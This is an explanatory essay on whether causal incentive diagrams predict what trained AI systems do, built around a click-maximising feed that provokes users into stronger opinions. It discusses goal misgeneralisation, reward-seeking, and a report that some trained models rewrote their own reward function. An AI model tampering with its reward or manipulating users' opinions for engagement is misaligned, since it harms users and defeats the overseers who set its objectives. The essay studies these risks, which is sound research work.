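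Users could help decide how much influence to allow. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias. These answers concern open persuasion, but a feed can change someone's opinion without taking a position, by choosing which of other people's posts they see.

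## How well does a diagram predict what a trained system will do?

The incentive tests describe optimal policies, but companies deploy whatever policy training produces. In the running example, the optimal policy provokes every mild user. A trained recommender may fall short of that policy, or it may learn something that only looked like click-seeking during training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their Alignment Forum post that an agent's behaviour also depends on its computing limits, its learning algorithm and its interface with the environment.

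### Policies that fall short of the best

If a variable isn't on any path from a recommender's decision to a utility in the diagram, even a half-trained recommender can't gain clicks through it. This follows from the soundness proof for instrumental control incentives by Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*, which holds for any policy, optimal or not.

The proof for response incentives is weaker, since it shows only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable. In the university example, a grade predictor can ignore gender without losing accuracy. But if two grades are equally likely, it could use gender to choose between them and still be optimal. A predictor trained on a small sample might also pick up a chance correlation between gender and grades.

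When the test does find an incentive, what that implies about a trained policy depends on how strong the incentive is and how close training gets to the best policy. A recommender that provokes mild users with probability p gets 0.42 + 0.20p clicks. If training gets within 0.01 clicks of the best policy, p must be at least 0.95. If provoking those users added only 0.005 clicks instead of 0.20, a policy with the same shortfall might never provoke anyone. We can't tell from the graph which case we are in, because it doesn't show the strength of an incentive.

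A system may also never try a behaviour during training that would increase its reward. Suppose a user's opinion changes only after five opposing posts in a row, and an untrained recommender shows opposing posts 5% of the time. The chance of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, so a recommender trained on a few thousand simulated users would almost certainly never produce such a run. With 40 million real users and five posts each, about a dozen such runs would occur, though the recommender would still have to distinguish their effect from chance.

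Sometimes several policies are optimal, and which one a system learns depends on details of training. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a video recommender that has data on whether each user prefers comedy or drama. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive, so the recommender can get everyone to watch either by always matching preferences or by always showing addictive content. If its data were wrong for 5% of users, matching would get an average reward of 0.95, while addictive content would still get 1.

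### Goals that fit the training data

A policy that was optimal in training may pursue a different goal in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams to define this problem, known as goal misgeneralisation. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. The agent misgeneralises if, in a new situation, it competently pursues a different goal and so scores very poorly on the original one.

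Provocative posts are best for getting clicks from the mild users in the feed and for giving them strong opinions. A recommender trained only on these users would therefore learn to show provocative posts whichever of the two goals it pursued. If the company then launched in a country where people with strong opinions click only 10% of the time, whatever they see, provocative posts would get 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14 clicks there, and neutral posts 0.37. A recommender that pursued clicks would switch to neutral posts, but one that pursued strong opinions would keep showing provocative ones.

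The paper proves that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in an ambiguous training environment, it may produce one that misgeneralises. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. Langosco, Koch and colleagues observed misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

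Even if all the feedback is correct, a model may not learn the intended task. Suppose a model is trained to say whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The model might learn to judge the code or to predict the engineer's label, and these give different answers only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. It is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, because any model that performs optimally on the feedback has to reproduce them.

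### Does reward become the aim?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't expect a trained system to pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, he says, whether or not the system represents the reward. He imagines training an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the habits that get rubbish into the bin. The AI may later work out what the button does, but it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training never rewarded seizing it. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change its habits.

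Paul Christiano replied that a system that understands its situation well should get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should tend to favour reward-seeking. Which of them is right may depend on whether training includes cases where the system can get reward without doing the task. The training by Denison and colleagues included many such cases, and some of their models later rewrote their reward function occasionally.

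Turner's argument only slightly weakens the case against click-maximising feeds. If provoking users gets clicks during training, training reinforces provoking them, whether or not the recommender represents clicks. The argument matters more for rewards that the system never obtained in training, such as those it could get by editing its own reward function. The diagram shows that such tampering would increase reward, but not that the trained system would tamper.

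Kenton and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by treating the whole training process as the agent. They compare a trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Incentive analysis is similarly more informative about which policies training would select than about how a finished policy would react to a new situation.

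### One wrong arrow

The tests also require us to know the causal structure. Suppose an irritable temperament makes people more likely to form strong opinions and also affects what they click on. Two analysts draw diagrams of the feed with arrows from temperament to both later opinion and clicks, but only one adds an arrow from later opinion to clicks. Only that diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

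Records of posts, opinions and clicks may not show whether users' opinions affect their clicks. After provocative posts, 80% of mild users in the feed form strong opinions and click at a rate of 0.70, while the rest click at a rate of 0.30. We would see the same figures if opinions had no effect on clicks and provocative posts made the most irritable 80% both form strong opinions and click more. To find out, researchers would have to change users' opinions without using provocative posts and see whether their clicks changed.

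In a safety check, leaving out a needed arrow is worse than adding an unnecessary one, because the omission can make a manipulative design look safe, while the extra arrow can only raise a false alarm. The person checking should therefore include an arrow when unsure whether it belongs, even though this will flag more harmless designs.

Missing variables cause similar problems. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) gives the example of someone who thinks the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with their medication, then learns that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Vassend's method for constructing influence diagrams requires the graph to include every effect that two of its variables share, but he describes this as a tentative assumption because new evidence may reveal an overlooked effect.

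Some variables are hard to define precisely enough to draw arrows from. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, which is difficult for a user's opinion. A documentary and a conversation with a friend might lead someone to the same survey answer but different clicking habits, so the effect of opinion on clicks may have no single value.

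Everitt and colleagues concede that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. Suppose opinions affect clicks only during election campaigns. We could draw a separate set of nodes for each week and include the arrow from opinions to clicks only in campaign weeks, but we would need to know the campaign dates in advance. If we drew the arrow in every week, the graph would admit an incentive even when opinions had no effect.

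A diagram of individual decisions can also miss influence that works through the policy as a whole. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent whose action doesn't affect its own utility, but whose policy does, by changing how another agent behaves. On a platform, the other agent could be the people who create posts. Showing one user an angry post doesn't change what creators make, but a policy of promoting anger may lead them to make angrier posts that get more clicks. A diagram of a single recommendation would have no path from the decision to clicks through the creators' behaviour. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use this kind of influence.

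### The actor and the critic

An analyst who chooses the right variables can still miss an incentive by misidentifying the agent. Actor-critic systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The action affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. The critic then adjusts its estimates to match the rewards the system receives.

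Suppose we draw only the critic as an agent. Its utility is

−(R − Y)²,

where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. This diagram seems reasonable, since training scores the critic on its accuracy. But neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the test finds no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues credit Christiano with raising this problem, and they agree that the verdict is wrong because the system as a whole does influence the state to get more reward.

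In the feed, the critic would learn that provocative posts get 0.62 clicks from mild users and neutral posts get 0.42, so the actor would show provocative posts. If provocative posts stopped changing opinions, they would get only 0.30. Once the critic learned this, the actor would switch to neutral posts. The system therefore adapts to how its posts affect users, even though the critic only makes predictions and the actor only follows them.

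A mechanised causal graph shows the connection:

rule for the state → critic's policy → actor's policy

No arrow runs directly from the rule for the state to the actor's policy, because changing that rule wouldn't change the actor's choice if the critic's estimates stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues' procedure converts this graph into an influence diagram with two agents that have different utilities. The single-agent tests don't apply to that diagram, and Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need to develop a test for the actor's and critic's joint influence.

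As with Q-learning, drawing the whole system as one agent gives the right answer, because the state then lies on a path from action to reward. Adding detail about a system's components can therefore make the analysis less reliable if we apply the single-agent test to only one component.

### Testing for intention

Researchers can also test an agent's behaviour directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed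 anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

People often act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. The full definition therefore lets several outcomes together count as reasons, but excludes any that aren't needed to persuade her, such as being added to the charity's mailing list.

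The feed is an example of how a simple version of the test could mislead. Suppose a company found a way to give every user a strong opinion before they saw any posts, then retrained the recommender. The new recommender would still show provocative posts, because users with strong opinions click on them more. The company might wrongly conclude that the old recommender hadn't been showing them in order to change opinions. In the earlier calculation, guaranteeing mild users the opinions that provocative posts would have given them removed most of the gap between the two batches, so changing opinions was most, but not all, of the reason for showing them those posts.

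The paper defines intention in two ways, one based on the agent's own model of the world and the other based only on how its behaviour adapts. It shows that the two definitions agree if the agent performs optimally under every relevant change and adapts only to gain utility. Real systems rarely meet these conditions in full. The paper applies the behavioural definition to reinforcement learning agents and language models, but a recommender that has finished training may not adapt at all, so researchers would have to retrain it to test it this way.

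### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer about whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead measures how well a goal explains behaviour. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

max over β of E[log π_β(action | observations) − log(1/n)],

where π_β is a model of an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0, the model chooses at random, and a larger β makes it choose the best action more reliably. The formula finds the β that best predicts the real agent's behaviour, then measures how much better that prediction is than random guessing.

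The paper's example is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If the decision can't affect the goal, the score is zero.

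The measure can be applied to recommenders. The paper mentions a company that suspects its system of influencing users' preferences but doesn't know in what direction. In such cases, the method is to search a set of possible goals for the one that best explains the system's behaviour.

However, this measure could easily mislead in the feed. A recommender that provokes every mild user scores 0.69 both for pursuing clicks and for pursuing strong opinions, because the same posts are best for both. The measure also can't show how strong the incentive is, because rescaling a utility doesn't affect the score. It would still be 0.69 if provocation earned only one extra click in a million.

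It can't show that opinions influenced the decision either. If the company rewards clicks predicted from the user's original opinion, the recommender always shows mild users neutral posts. This perfectly fits the goal of keeping opinions mild, so the score for that goal is also 0.69, even though the recommender has no incentive to control opinions. Testing the recommender on many kinds of user would help, because the posts that get the most clicks would no longer always be the ones that change opinions the most or the least.

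### What a capable agent has to know

A recommender could learn by trial and error to exploit its effect on users, without any model of how they change. Two theorems suggest that the absence of such a model becomes less plausible as agents can handle a wider range of situations.

The first is Richens and Everitt's result, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), that an agent needs a causal model to cope with a wide range of changes. Their proof recovers an approximate model from the agent's decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs 2 and getting wet costs 10, so an agent should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.2. We tell it that, with probability m, we will make it rain, and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent switches to taking an umbrella when m passes 1/9, it must be treating the natural chance of rain, r, as the solution to

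1/9 + (8/9)r = 0.2,

which gives r = 0.1. Repeating this with other changes reveals more of what the agent has learned.

The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect utility through other variables, such as carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather. This excludes the cases where an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on the environment, including the feed. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that Richens and Everitt also assume we already know the agent's utility function. If the agent's goal has misgeneralised, we could misread its decisions and infer the wrong model.

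In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that face a variety of goals instead of changes to the environment. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of many-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and they show how to extract it. For example, we could offer a recommender a choice between two goals, to have at most k out of 100 provocations change a user's opinion or to have more than k do so. Its first action shows which goal it expects to be easier. We can estimate how often provocation works from the value of k at which its choice changes. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

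The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimise only the next step, so a myopic recommender needn't contain such a model. A general-purpose agent that plans far ahead would probably know how it affects people. But an agent can know how to manipulate someone without doing so, and neither theorem predicts which goals it will pursue.

### Have newer papers changed the tests?

Kenton and colleagues' 2022 warning about rules that depend on one another is still the main restriction on the tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses one diagram for the true environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it, and allows the agent's goal to differ from the training objective. The path test still works on each diagram, but its result applies only to an agent with that diagram's goal.

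In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) says the existing tests analyse incentives a system already has, and asks whether adding an incentive changes behaviour. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Matching resources such as thinking time to the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but more thinking time could help even an agent indifferent to incentives.
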